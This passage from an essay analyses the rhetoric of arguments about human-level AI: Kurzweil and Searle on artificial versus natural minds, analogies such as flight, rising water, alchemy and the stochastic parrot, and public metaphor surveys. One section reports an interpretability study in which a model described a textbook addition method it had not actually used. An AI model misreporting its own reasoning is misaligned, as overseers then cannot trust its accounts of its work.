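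Some of this agreement was easy to reach, since it is easier to sign a statement that something "may" happen or is "possible" than one that says it will. The first point also depends heavily on the definition of strong AGI, which places nearly everything abnormal after strong AGI arrives, and the *AI 2027* camp says in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier. Still, the statement corrected the false impression that the two camps expected very different things of the next few years. Both expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025, so if it does, neither can claim a victory over the other.

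The participants said they were working on measurements that could help distinguish the two futures sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor had already named some evidence that would count against their normal-technology view. They said the view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, and they acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

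## Reversing the contrast between artificial and natural

Instead of answering an objection, a speaker can weaken it by changing the value judgement it rests on. Much unease about artificial intelligence rests on the judgement that natural things are better than artificial ones. Shops advertise natural ingredients, and calling a smile artificial is a criticism. In *Autonomy & Artificiality*, the British philosopher Margaret Boden describes how this ranking affects comparisons between people and computers. When behaviourist psychologists compared people with rats, people could keep a little self-respect, because rats are at least alive. Being compared with computers seems demeaning because they are usually thought capable only of "dead, automatic tin-cannery". Warnick (2004), in *Rehabilitating AI*, identified a reversal of this ranking as one of the ways Kurzweil's book made its case.

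### Dissociation and philosophical pairs

A dissociation splits a notion into two parts, which Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca called term I, the lower-ranked part, and term II, the higher-ranked part. They modeled the pair on appearance and reality. When the hospital patient decides that the friend who stayed away was never a *real* friend, that friend is term I and real friends are term II. Konishi (2014) explains in *Dissociation in Reasoning and Argumentation* that term II also sets the standard by which term I falls short.

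Not every distinction ranks one thing above another. Van Rees (2002), in *Indicators Of Dissociation*, points out that Newtonian and quantum physics are both physics and equally respectable. A Dutch brewer's slogan, "You've got beer and you've got Grolsch", takes Grolsch out of the category of beer and ranks it above the rest. She adds that a definition is meant to clarify a discussion, while a dissociation is meant to decide it in the speaker's favour.

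Words such as "real", "true" and "pseudo" often signal a dissociation. According to ICAR, inverted commas do too, because they mark a word as term I. In his 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, Searle supposed for the sake of argument that computers would soon be more "intelligent" than people, using inverted commas to avoid granting the point in full.

Some dissociations are so familiar that speakers inherit them with one term already ranked above the other. These are called philosophical pairs, and ICAR's examples include opinion and science, and body and soul. A speaker can reverse a pair, as the French poet Paul Valéry did with the superficial and the deep when he wrote that the skin is the deepest thing there is. He kept depth as the standard but attributed it to the surface, which is easier for an audience to accept than being told to admire shallowness.

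Scholars disagree about how far general standards can be used to judge such moves. Konishi reports the rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa's objection that philosophical pairs presuppose true or essential meanings that words do not have. The philosopher Henry Johnstone doubted that dissociation has any general logic and thought that each dissociation has to be judged by the problem that produced it. Johnstone's advice suits arguments about AI, where speakers on both sides appeal to what intelligence *really* is but mean different things by it.

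### Two senses of "artificial"

"Artificial" always means made by people but only sometimes means imitation, and the two senses are easy to confuse. An artificial flower is silk or paper made to look like a flower. Artificial light also comes from something people made, but it is real light that you can read by.

Sceptics tend to treat artificial intelligence like artificial flowers, which only imitate real ones. Searle thought "simulated cognition" would have been a better name, but that name would have assumed the sceptics were right. Proponents compare artificial intelligence to artificial light, which is real light, or to aeroplanes, which really fly although they don't flap their wings. Both groups can use the phrase "artificial intelligence" without noticing that they disagree about what "artificial" means.

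The word "artificial" doesn't settle who is right, because whether an artificial thing is real depends on what we want it to be. A lamp gives real light but not real daylight, and a silk rose is a real decoration but not a real flower. Similarly, a chess computer has real intelligence if "intelligence" means finding good moves, a use of the word that Searle accepted. He would say that it doesn't if "intelligence" means having thoughts.

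That second claim is hard to check. Anyone can see whether a lamp lights the room, but we can't see thinking directly, even in other people. Someone reciting a memorised speech can look just like someone working out what to say. A proponent who compares AI to a lamp therefore has to explain what thinking is and why the machine's performance amounts to it, while a sceptic who compares it to an artificial flower has to explain what is missing.

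### Kurzweil's reversal

Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, does not set out his reversal in one place, but its parts fit together roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by a slow process and out of slow parts.
2. Technology continues evolution by faster means.
3. What matters in a mind is its pattern, not the material that carries it.
4. Therefore an intelligence that people build in better material will be a fuller form of intelligence than the one evolution built.

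The book's wording prepares readers for the conclusion. Kurzweil describes some people at the end of the twenty-first century as "still using carbon-based neurons", which makes the natural brain sound outdated and the artificial one sound like an upgrade.

In support of premise 1, Kurzweil writes that "neurons are extremely slow; electronic circuits are at least a million times faster". He calls neurons marvellous but adds that "we wouldn't build them the same way", because much of their complexity serves to keep the cell alive rather than to handle information. Circuits are indeed much faster than neurons, but a brain runs a huge number of neurons at once, so it can be fast even though each neuron is slow. Kurzweil (2013) later acknowledged this, repeating that electronic circuits are millions of times faster than biological ones but expecting that at first computers would need all of that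 extra speed to make up for doing less in parallel. His remark about keeping the cell alive also assumes that this work contributes nothing to the mind, which some neuroscientists now dispute.

Premise 2 comes from Kurzweil's definition of technology as "evolution by other means". In *Kurzweil's Consciousness*, Lucas (2005) tests this definition on cigarettes, nuclear missiles and airport security. If these also continue evolution, then continuing evolution is no sign of progress. If they don't, Kurzweil needs some way to tell which technologies do. Natural selection doesn't aim at intelligence, and bacteria have flourished for billions of years without a brain. Kurzweil's wording suggests that evolution does have this aim, as when he writes that it "cleverly" created organisms that went on to invent faster computing.

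Kurzweil also claimed that the pace of this process does not depend on any particular material or invention. The critic Edward Rothstein, at a panel printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), found this idea "extremely suggestive" and thought that it would change how people should think about technology if someone could formalise it. He was still not convinced that machines would take the path Kurzweil described.

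Premise 3 appears in the book as the prediction that "we will be software, not hardware". The theologian Michael DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology*, objects that this prediction reduces a person's spiritual, bodily and social life to patterns that a future machine could decode and transfer to another material. His objection is stronger against the hope of moving people into computers than against the prediction of an intelligent machine, which wouldn't have to reproduce any particular person.

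Searle had objected to the premise on different grounds in 1980, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. He wrote that his stomach processes information at some level of description, since one can treat its inputs and outputs as data. If processing information were enough for a mind, stomachs would have minds. Kurzweil could reply that only the right pattern counts and that a stomach's is far too simple, but he would then have to say which pattern is right, and in 1999 nobody could. Kurzweil proposed to find out by studying the brain in detail, and Lucas notes the irony that anyone who wants to leave the flesh behind must first concentrate on it.

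Premise 3 is probably the most persuasive, because it draws on the much older pair of soul and body. Readers used to ranking the soul above the body will easily rank software above hardware. Using Valéry's method, Kurzweil keeps that ranking and moves the machine to its upper side, and the word "spiritual" in his title helps him do so. According to Konishi, a textbook by Warnick and Edward Inch suggests asking of any dissociation how widely the audience accepts the ranking it relies on, and whether a more widely accepted ranking opposes it. Many readers rank mind above matter, but many also rank the living above the lifeless, so the reversal will persuade some and repel others, whether or not premise 3 is true.

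Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a standard for what makes one intelligence "fuller" than another. If intelligence is above all finding patterns quickly, the machine ranks higher under the locus of essence, because it would best embody what intelligence is. Someone who thinks intelligence is essentially good judgement in a mortal creature would rank the machine lower.

### The simulated stomach

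Searle and Kurzweil argued about premise 3 using the example of a pizza. In his review, Searle compared a computer model of the brain with a computer model of the stomach. However perfect the stomach model was, nobody would push a pizza into the computer and expect it to be digested. He thought it was the same mistake to expect a computer to be conscious because it simulated a conscious brain.

In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil answered that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest the pizza. He argued that his third category, the "functionally equivalent re-creation", would likewise reproduce the brain's causal powers. As evidence, he cited devices that already do part of the nervous system's work in people with deafness or Parkinson's disease.

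Kurzweil was right about the artificial stomach, but it is not a counterexample to what Searle had written. Searle's example was a computer running a model. Kurzweil replaced it with a device that breaks down food, which is what Searle called a duplication. Searle did not object to duplications. His review even recommended that anyone who wanted to build a conscious machine follow the example of the artificial heart, by first finding out how the organ does its job and then building something with an equally effective mechanism.

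Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" was "ambiguous precisely between simulation and duplication" and so "just disguises" the difference "for one step". The charge is fair. Two things can be equivalent in one respect and not in another, so the phrase means little until someone specifies the respect.

| Device | Equivalent to the original in | Not equivalent in |
|---|---|---|
| Computer model of a stomach | Showing what would happen to a meal | Digesting it |
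| Artificial stomach | Digesting a meal | Being living tissue |
| Pocket calculator | Giving the answers to sums | Having the thoughts of someone doing sums |
| Cochlear implant | Sending usable signals to the auditory nerve | Hearing, which still needs the rest of the brain |

The last row matters because implants were Kurzweil's best evidence. According to Searle, Kurzweil argued in the book that if doctors could replace one part of the brain's work without loss, they could go on replacing parts until nothing biological was left. Searle called this a slippery slope and thought that, by making the argument, Kurzweil gave up the book's main thesis that only computation matters, because an implant works by acting physically on a brain. He contrasted the treatment of Parkinson's disease, which changes the brain whatever anyone thinks about it, with another of Kurzweil's examples, in which strands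 of DNA solved a puzzle about a salesman's route. The strands stand for cities only because somebody interprets them that way.

Kurzweil could accept most of this and keep his conclusion. Any working computer has physical effects, so he could say that a computer running the right program, connected in the right way, would have the causal powers needed for consciousness. Gradual replacement of the brain would then still support the possibility of conscious machines, as it does in Stephen Law's thought experiment. But today's implants send signals to a brain that is already conscious, so they can't show what would happen once the whole brain had been replaced.

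Searle's comparison also has a gap, because some simulations do what the original does. If a computer models a pocket calculator in every detail, the model's answers are as good as the calculator's. Likewise, a simulated translator produces usable translations, even though a simulated storm makes nobody wet. So Searle needs the further premise that consciousness is more like digestion than like arithmetic. His argument for it, the Chinese Room, is as disputed as the premise itself. If intelligence means producing good results, it is clearly more like arithmetic, which is why Searle could grant Kurzweil's forecasts of what computers would do.

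### Life and computation in 2025

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, makes an ambitious case for continuity between living things and computers in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that life was literally computational from the beginning. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a machine would need instructions to reproduce itself, along with a part that follows them to build the new machine and a part that copies them for the new machine to use. Biologists later found that living cells work in much this way, with the instructions in DNA.

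Agüera y Arcas also describes an experiment in which his group filled a computer with short random programs, then repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result and separated them again. Each program could overwrite parts of the other. Eventually programs that copied themselves appeared and spread, although nobody had written one. He sees this as a small model of how life could begin, and goes on to explain intelligence as prediction, which machines can do as well as animals.

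Kurzweil put the artificial above the natural, whereas Agüera y Arcas denies that the two are deeply different. His experiment is good evidence that self-copying can arise from simple computation without a designer. It is weaker evidence that everything living things do is computation, because the programs never had to find food, keep warm or repair themselves.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks consciousness may depend on exactly such activities. He defends this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), which takes the name biological naturalism from Searle. Intelligence and consciousness go together in people, but Seth sees no reason why making a machine more intelligent should also make it conscious. He points out that the same program can run on many computers because engineers have kept software and hardware separate,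 whereas brains have no such clean division. A neuron's activity is closely tied to what the neuron is made of and to the work of staying alive, and this activity keeps changing the neuron's structure. So it may be impossible to extract a pattern from a brain without losing something important. Seth also theorizes that the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that conscious experience grows out of that task.

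Kurzweil had set aside the processes by which a neuron keeps itself alive as unrelated to information, but Seth thinks experience may start with them. He presents this as a reason to doubt that AI could be conscious, not as proof that it couldn't be, and he thinks artificial consciousness would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things. One reply is that aeroplanes fly without feathers, even though birds depend on them for flight. Similarly, the connection between mind and life in brains shows how evolution made conscious creatures, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to make them.

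The two authors could agree about how capable machines will become, but they disagree about whether a machine that computes everything a living body does would therefore be alive. This is the same issue as in the pizza example, but about metabolism instead of digestion.

### What a charge of bias can prove

Kurzweil called Searle's view of consciousness "biology-centric" and predicted that it would "go the way of other human-centric beliefs". The charge works against anyone whose only reason for denying that machines can be conscious is that they aren't biological, because that reason assumes the conclusion. Searle came close to this when he wrote that it was "out of the question, for purely neurobiological reasons" that a computer was conscious. In the same review he admitted that we have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness, which makes it hard to see how neurobiology could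 rule anything out so firmly.

But the charge of prejudice doesn't show that the material is irrelevant. An electrician who insists on copper wire instead of string isn't prejudiced, because string doesn't carry a current. Whether consciousness depends on its material in this way is a question of fact. Searle and Seth both give reasons to think it depends on something ordinary computers lack, and anyone who wants to refute them has to address those reasons.

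Kurzweil's comparison with other human-centred beliefs has the same limit. People gave up the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth because of astronomical evidence. The belief was flattering, which was a good reason to re-examine it but did not make it false.

Seth argues that people are inclined to see minds in anything that resembles them in ways they care about, especially anything that uses language. The charge of being human-centred may therefore apply as much to people who feel that a chatbot must be conscious as to people who feel that it can't be.

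### Which of these arguments bear on dates

Most of these arguments have no bearing on when human-level AI will arrive. If Seth is right, a machine could match people at every intellectual task next year without being conscious.

If life and computation are continuous, there is one less reason to think that human-level AI will never arrive, but this doesn't show when it will. Agüera y Arcas had already argued in 2023, in an essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, that AGI was here. The essay based its argument on the range of things language models could do, and readers can assess that argument without deciding whether cells compute.

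Kurzweil's reversal touches on timing in a passage that Searle quotes. Kurzweil observes that evolution took a few billion years to produce intelligence and that people have made a good start in a few thousand, and he adds, "We are likely to finish the job in a few more decades." This would follow only if we knew how much of the job was left, which we can't infer from "a good start" or from the slowness of evolution. Engineers might be a thousand times faster than evolution and still need a million years. Kurzweil based his dates on the growth of computing power, which needs separate examination.

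Doubts about whether a mind's pattern can be separated from its material could also affect forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, if copying a brain were the only way to build it. Engineers would have to wait until neuroscientists knew which features of the brain to copy, and there might be many. But Kurzweil's prologue also describes another route, in which engineers train artificial neural networks to understand language and then have them read the world's literature. Language models, which were built without scanning a brain, came from something much closer to this second route.

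A biological argument would bear directly on when human-level AI might arrive if it showed that some ability, and not only some feeling, depended on being alive. For instance, one could argue that only a creature with a body and needs of its own can tell what matters in an unfamiliar situation. If so, human-level AI might have to wait for a very different kind of machine. This claim is easier to test than a claim about consciousness, because a machine without a body or needs would refute it by reliably coping with unfamiliar situations.

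## Metaphors and analogies for machine intelligence

Arguments about human-level AI often use analogies, such as the simulated stomach and the aeroplane without feathers. In an analogy, a speaker explains or predicts one thing, the target, from its likeness to a more familiar thing, the source. For example, physics teachers compare an electric current, the target, with water in a pipe, the source. In a metaphor, the speaker implies the comparison without stating it, as when people say that current flows. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca called metaphor a condensed analogy.

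An analogy carries some features of the source over to the target and leaves others out. Pupils who know that more pressure pushes more water through a pipe can guess correctly that a higher voltage pushes more current through a wire. But they may also carry over too much and wonder how the water gets into the wire, a risk that Gupta, Atef and colleagues (2024) describe in *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?*.

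As an argument, an analogy has this form:

1. The source has features A and B.
2. The target has feature A.
3. Therefore the target probably has feature B.

The conclusion is only as good as the connection between A and B. Water leaks because it is a liquid, which a current is not, so the guess about the socket fails. Three questions help to test any comparison:

- Which likeness does the speaker claim?
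- Is it the likeness that the conclusion needs?
- What would show that the comparison fails?

Most metaphors and analogies for AI describe what a machine is or how it works. People who use one to argue that human-level AI is near or far away also need a premise about timing, which they often leave unstated.

### Brains and aeroplanes

Early computers became known as "electronic brains", and researchers soon began to describe brains as computers. In *Lost in Translation*, the Latvian philosopher Māris Kūlis places this metaphor in a long series, after comparisons of the universe to clockwork and the human body to a steam engine. He remarks that even if we are like steam engines, it doesn't follow that we should eat coal.

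Many researchers mean the comparison between brains and computers literally. They think that a brain computes, because it takes in information and transforms it. An ability that no computation could reproduce would refute the comparison, but nobody has demonstrated one. If these researchers are right, some possible computer could do whatever a brain does, so human-level AI is possible. To conclude that it is near, one must also assume that the right programs will follow soon after the computing power, since a powerful computer can't match a brain without them.

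Writers use the comparison with flight to answer the claim that a machine must copy the brain to match it. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out that inventors succeeded at flight when they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Their point is that engineers can achieve one of nature's results by other means. The analogy would fail for any human ability that turned out to depend on a feature of living brains that engineers couldn't replace.

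Flight is less useful for predicting dates. In October 1903 The New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December. Proponents like to cite this story, but Leonardo da Vinci had designed flying machines four centuries earlier and could also have pointed to birds as proof that flight was possible. The proponents' argument assumes that AI is now where flight was in 1903, not where it was in 1500. The Wrights had a light engine, wind tunnel measurements and gliders that already worked, so a proponent should say what AI's equivalents are.

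The history of flight is also an imperfect analogy for human-level AI. Aeroplanes fly faster and carry more weight than birds, but after more than a century no aircraft can land on a twig, find its own food and raise young. If AI followed the same course, machines would far surpass people at some tasks but never match them across most tasks.

### Rising water and career ladders

In 1998 Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and the growing abilities of computers to water flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memory were in the lowlands, already under water. The flood had reached the foothills, where he placed chess and theorem proving. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social skills were the peaks, which he expected to be submerged within another half century.

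Moravec's metaphor of AI as a rising flood makes the nearness of human-level AI seem like something we can observe. But his figure of a half century came from his estimate of the rate of progress, and progress could stall. The metaphor also assumes that AI has a single level, since water can't cover a peak and leave the valley beside it dry. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, by contrast, have described AI as having a "jagged frontier". In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) explain that this means systems are superhuman in some areas and far below people in others.

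Moravec's defenders could reply that the water has risen evenly and the map had the wrong heights. If a machine writes passable poems before it can clear a table, then poetry was lower ground than we thought. But anyone who sets the heights only after seeing which tasks machines master will always find that the water rose evenly, and can't predict which task machines will master next. Moravec did set some heights in advance. He placed hand-eye coordination above theorem proving, which looks right so far. He also made social skill a peak, which looks less secure because many people already enjoy talking to chatbots.

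Another common picture is a ladder of schooling and careers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared two earlier models to a high-school student and a college student, and the new one to an expert with a PhD. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn a similar ladder in 2024. His ran from a preschooler (GPT-2) to a clever high-school student (GPT-4), and on to machines that could do an AI researcher's job, which he thought plausible by 2027. The argument runs:

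1. Successive models have performed like people at successive stages of education.
2. People who reach one stage usually reach the next within a few years.
3. Therefore models will soon perform like people at the next stage.

The second premise holds for people because the same person goes on growing and learning. Developers had to build each new AI model, since GPT-4 did not grow into GPT-5, and the name of a stage is not evidence that they will succeed with the next one. They may have good evidence that they will, such as a steady trend in test results, but then the ladder only illustrates a forecast that the trend supports.

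A stage of education also implies a range of other abilities. Someone with a doctorate in chemistry can almost certainly book a flight and notice when an instruction makes no sense. A machine's exam results don't guarantee these abilities, and *AI 2027* and its critics agreed that AI might still fail at booking flights in 2029. The comparison fails if a model passes doctoral exams but can't get through an intern's first morning. The artist Angie Wang drew another distinction, between language models and her small child. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* quotes her as saying that a toddler has a life and learns language to describe it, while a language model has no life to describe.

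The same comparison can be sound when it supports a different conclusion. The advice "Treat the chatbot like an intern and check its work" assumes only that both are quick, willing and sometimes wrong. A forecast based on the same comparison also assumes that machines, like interns, tend to progress to more senior work.

### Alchemy

Sceptics also use analogies. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists. Alchemists, he wrote, had been so successful at extracting mercury from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. They failed, but they developed useful ovens and crucibles. Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had likewise had some early successes, stayed confident when they met difficulties, and produced useful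 tools.

Dreyfus compared artificial intelligence research to alchemy because he saw early success followed by disappointment in both. But many projects that eventually succeed, including flight, go through the same pattern. The alchemists failed because no chemical process can turn one metal into another. Dreyfus therefore needed to show that digital computers were equally unsuited to intelligence, and he argued for that separately, based on how people cope with ambiguity and pick out what matters. The comparison with alchemy added no evidence to those arguments. It would fail if computers did the things he thought they couldn't, and they have since done many of them.

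Physicists have used particle accelerators to turn tiny amounts of other metals into gold, so the alchemists' goal was achievable, though by a method they couldn't have imagined. The history of alchemy is therefore much better evidence that a particular method will fail than that its goal can never be reached.

In 2017, the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi used the same metaphor for a different purpose when he told a large AI conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He meant that researchers often got their systems to work without knowing why. He pointed out that alchemists had also invented things that worked. Someone can accept Rahimi's comparison, reject Dreyfus's and expect human-level AI soon, because researchers can get good results before anyone understands them.

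### The stochastic parrot

The sceptics' best-known image comes from a paper about the risks of large language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Their reasoning, part of which comes from earlier work by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, is roughly this:

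1. A language model learns only from text, which is the form of language.
2. Meaning connects those forms with something else, such as things in the world or what a speaker intends.
3. Nothing can learn this connection from form alone.
4. Therefore a language model has no access to meaning, however fluent its text.

On this account, readers supply the meaning because they are used to fluent text coming from a person. The paper also cited empirical evidence that models lost their apparent understanding when researchers removed accidental clues from the tests. It raised concerns that fluent text could mislead people and spread prejudices found in the training data. It gave no date for human-level AI, but it expressed doubt that beating tests of language understanding "brings us any closer" to systems that understand language in general.

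Bender and Koller defended the third premise in 2020 with a story about an octopus, which Elizabeth Weil used as the starting point for her profile of Bender in New York Magazine. A clever octopus taps the cable that carries messages between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of the people, but then the other asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer. A commenter on Language Hat's *Linguist vs. Chatbots*, a blog post about the profile, replied that most people's ideas about bear attacks also come from what they have heard, so the information could be in the messages. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question and got useless answers. Today's chatbots give sensible advice, so the question no longer distinguishes them from people, though their answers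 don't prove that they understand bears.

On 4 December 2022, four days after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." The joke might be read as an argument that people also produce words by prediction and understand what they say, so producing words by prediction does not rule out understanding. That would be a fair reply to anyone who says that a model can't understand because it only predicts words. It does not answer the argument in the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which depends on what models learn from, and hardly anyone believes that they themselves speak without any reference to meaning.

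Bender told Weil that people are not parrots and do not just spit out words according to probabilities. She said that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they take themselves as a reference point and "devalue that to match what the language model can do". She also thinks that comparing brains with computers undervalues people. Her remark about motives may be true of some people, but it isn't a reason to think that models lack understanding. Her better argument is that language is something people do together to reach a shared understanding, which requires each of them to intend something.

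By early 2023 the phrase "stochastic parrot" was losing its force through overuse. *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors*, an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, leaned towards the parrot side of the debate. It described the phrase as illuminating at first, but argued that it now worked "like a flag", showing which side somebody was on. The essay also criticised Sam Altman's tweet, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", as an untestable half-joke that made further discussion look pointless.

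Bender kept using the parrot metaphor, and in March 2025 she debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had led the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", at the Computer History Museum in California. The museum titled its account of the debate *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). The "sparks" metaphor implies a forecast, because a spark comes just before a fire, although most sparks go out without starting one.

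### How well the parrot fits later results

The first premise of the parrot argument fits current models less well than earlier ones. Many current models also learn from images, and developers train them on whether their code runs and whether their answers to mathematical problems are correct. If a defender replies that pixels and test results are only more form, it is hard to see what could count as access to meaning, since people also learn about the world through signals from their eyes and ears.

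"Haphazardly stitching" has also become a poor description. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a study of the inner workings of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, they found a representation of the planned rhyme, "rabbit", before the model had begun the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. So a model that produces one word at a time can still prepare for a word that comes much later.

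Another result from the same study fits the parrot metaphor. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the one. Its internal computation had instead estimated the rough size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately. The explanation resembled what people write about addition but did not describe what the model had done. People also misreport their own reasoning, but Bender and her co-authors warned about this kind of text, which sounds right whether or not it is true.

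In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, so the models could not have repeated solutions they had seen, but they could have recombined familiar techniques, as human contestants do. If "parrot" covers recombination that good, calling a machine a parrot no longer implies that it will do badly.

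Lewis Liu's Greenland test suggests the opposite. The models that mistook a page about a real crisis for a fabrication seem to have given more weight to patterns in their training data than to the page itself. A person returning from a year without news might also doubt the page, but could then check it.

These results count against the claim that language models only shuffle phrases, but they cannot settle whether a model means anything by what it writes. The claim about shuffling matters more for a forecast. A parrot in the original sense ought to fail whenever a task requires more than familiar phrases, and such failures would be evidence that human-level AI is some way off. The question of meaning matters less because a machine could succeed at the tasks without meaning anything, as Searle was willing to grant Kurzweil.

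### Autocomplete

Many sceptics call language models "autocomplete", after the phone feature that suggests the next word. The two are alike in that a language model produces its text piece by piece from calculated probabilities. In *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, the science writer James Gleick traces the method to Claude Shannon, who applied it one letter at a time.

Anyone who concludes that a system trained to predict text must remain limited has to assume that prediction requires only shallow knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has countered with the example of a detective novel whose last page reads "The murderer is", followed by a name. Predicting the name well means working out who did it. The example shows how demanding good prediction can be, but not that a given model meets that demand, since it might guess from the habits of crime writers. Describing a model as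 a text predictor also leaves out later training, in which developers reward it for useful or correct answers and no longer only for likely ones.

"Autocomplete" describes how a model delivers its output. Adding "just" implies that the model can do little more than a phone keyboard, and a single working computer program written by a chatbot refutes that. Defenders of the technology have used the word too, as when the economics writer Noah Smith and a co-author called their essay in defence of generative AI "autocomplete for everything".

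### What the public compares AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like". They recruited about a thousand people a month through an online survey platform, for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and matched them to the US population by gender, ethnicity, education and age. After removing answers that looked chatbot-written, they had 11,790 metaphors, which they sorted into twenty groups with software and by hand. The table lists some of these.

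| AI is like a … | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Mirror | 4% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

The parrot is not among the twenty groups of metaphors. The closest group is the mirror, which includes things that imitate people, and it became less common. Cheng and her colleagues also used language software to score each metaphor. Over the period, the share that made AI seem human rose by 34 per cent and average warmth rose by 41 per cent, while average competence fell by 8 per cent. The measure of human-likeness is rough because it depends on whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Somebody who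 called AI a teacher only because it answers questions would still count as making it seem human.

People who used warm and competent metaphors for AI, or compared it to a brain or a god, tended to trust it more and to be more willing to use it. Those who called it a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI together accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The twenty groups of metaphors accounted for another 3 per cent, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6, leaving most of the variation unexplained. Cheng and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Calling AI a friend may be a result of trusting it rather than a cause. Everyone answered the question about metaphors first, which may also have influenced their answers about trust.

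Anthis and colleagues held 57 interviews with people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets, none later than June 2024. The interviewees mostly placed AI somewhere on a range from tool to coworker. One dismissed "coworker" as a marketing ploy, while another thought of a chatbot as an "early proto-entity". The researchers suggest that comparing AI to a parrot appealed to people who disliked hype, but the remark they quote in support, a complaint that people "just want to predict", doesn't mention parrots. They did not measure whether any of these metaphors changed anyone's mind.

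To test whether a metaphor changes people's attitudes to AI, researchers have to assign the metaphor themselves. Khadpe and colleagues did so in 2020, describing an AI agent to some users as, for instance, a young child and to others as a teenager. According to Kūlis, users rated the agent more favourably when the description suggested low competence, even though it performed equally well. Gupta and colleagues report that descriptions suggesting high competence made users less willing to adopt it. In the American survey, however, people who chose metaphors suggesting competence were more willing to adopt AI. The two findings are compatible if people choose flattering metaphors after good experiences with AI, but are disappointed when someone else's flattering description raises their expectations.

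Experiments outside AI have also tested the effects of metaphor. In one well-known series, people who read about crime described as a virus favoured rehabilitation more, and punishment less, than people who read about it described as a beast. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor, so we shouldn't assume that a single word has much effect.

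None of these researchers asked people when they expected human-level AI. Researchers could describe the same test results to some readers as a student's progress and to others as better autocomplete, then ask both groups when they expect human-level AI.

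## Numbers and trend lines as arguments for nearness

Metaphors such as a ladder or a rising flood can illustrate a forecast but can't supply its date, which proponents usually take from a trend in some number. Many arguments from such trends draw on the locus of quantity, the premise that a larger amount counts for more, which Warnick found in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

A story from that book shows how the locus can work. An inventor asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the emperor has handed over about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. Filling the whole board would take rice fields covering twice the Earth's surface, oceans included. Kurzweil points out that computers had doubled in speed and capacity about 32 times since the 1940s, so "we have finished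 the first half of the chessboard".

The arithmetic in the chessboard story is right, and people do underestimate repeated doubling. But the board has a halfway point only because it has 64 squares, and computing has no fixed number of doublings. The thirty-third doubling multiplies computing power by two, just as the third did. The story is also about rice, where only the amount matters, and a reader picturing the rice may not ask whether intelligence is also only a matter of quantity.

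With its premises written out, the trend argument runs:

1. A certain quantity has grown steadily.
2. It will keep growing at that rate for long enough.
3. It tracks intelligence, so a machine that reaches the human amount will be about as intelligent as a person.
4. We know the human level on its scale.
5. Therefore human-level AI will arrive at about the time the quantity reaches that level.

Unlike most of the arguments about minds and materials, this one implies a date if all four premises are true. The locus of quantity supports premise 3. Proponents tend to present premise 1 most carefully because they have a graph to support it.

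### Computing power and the brain

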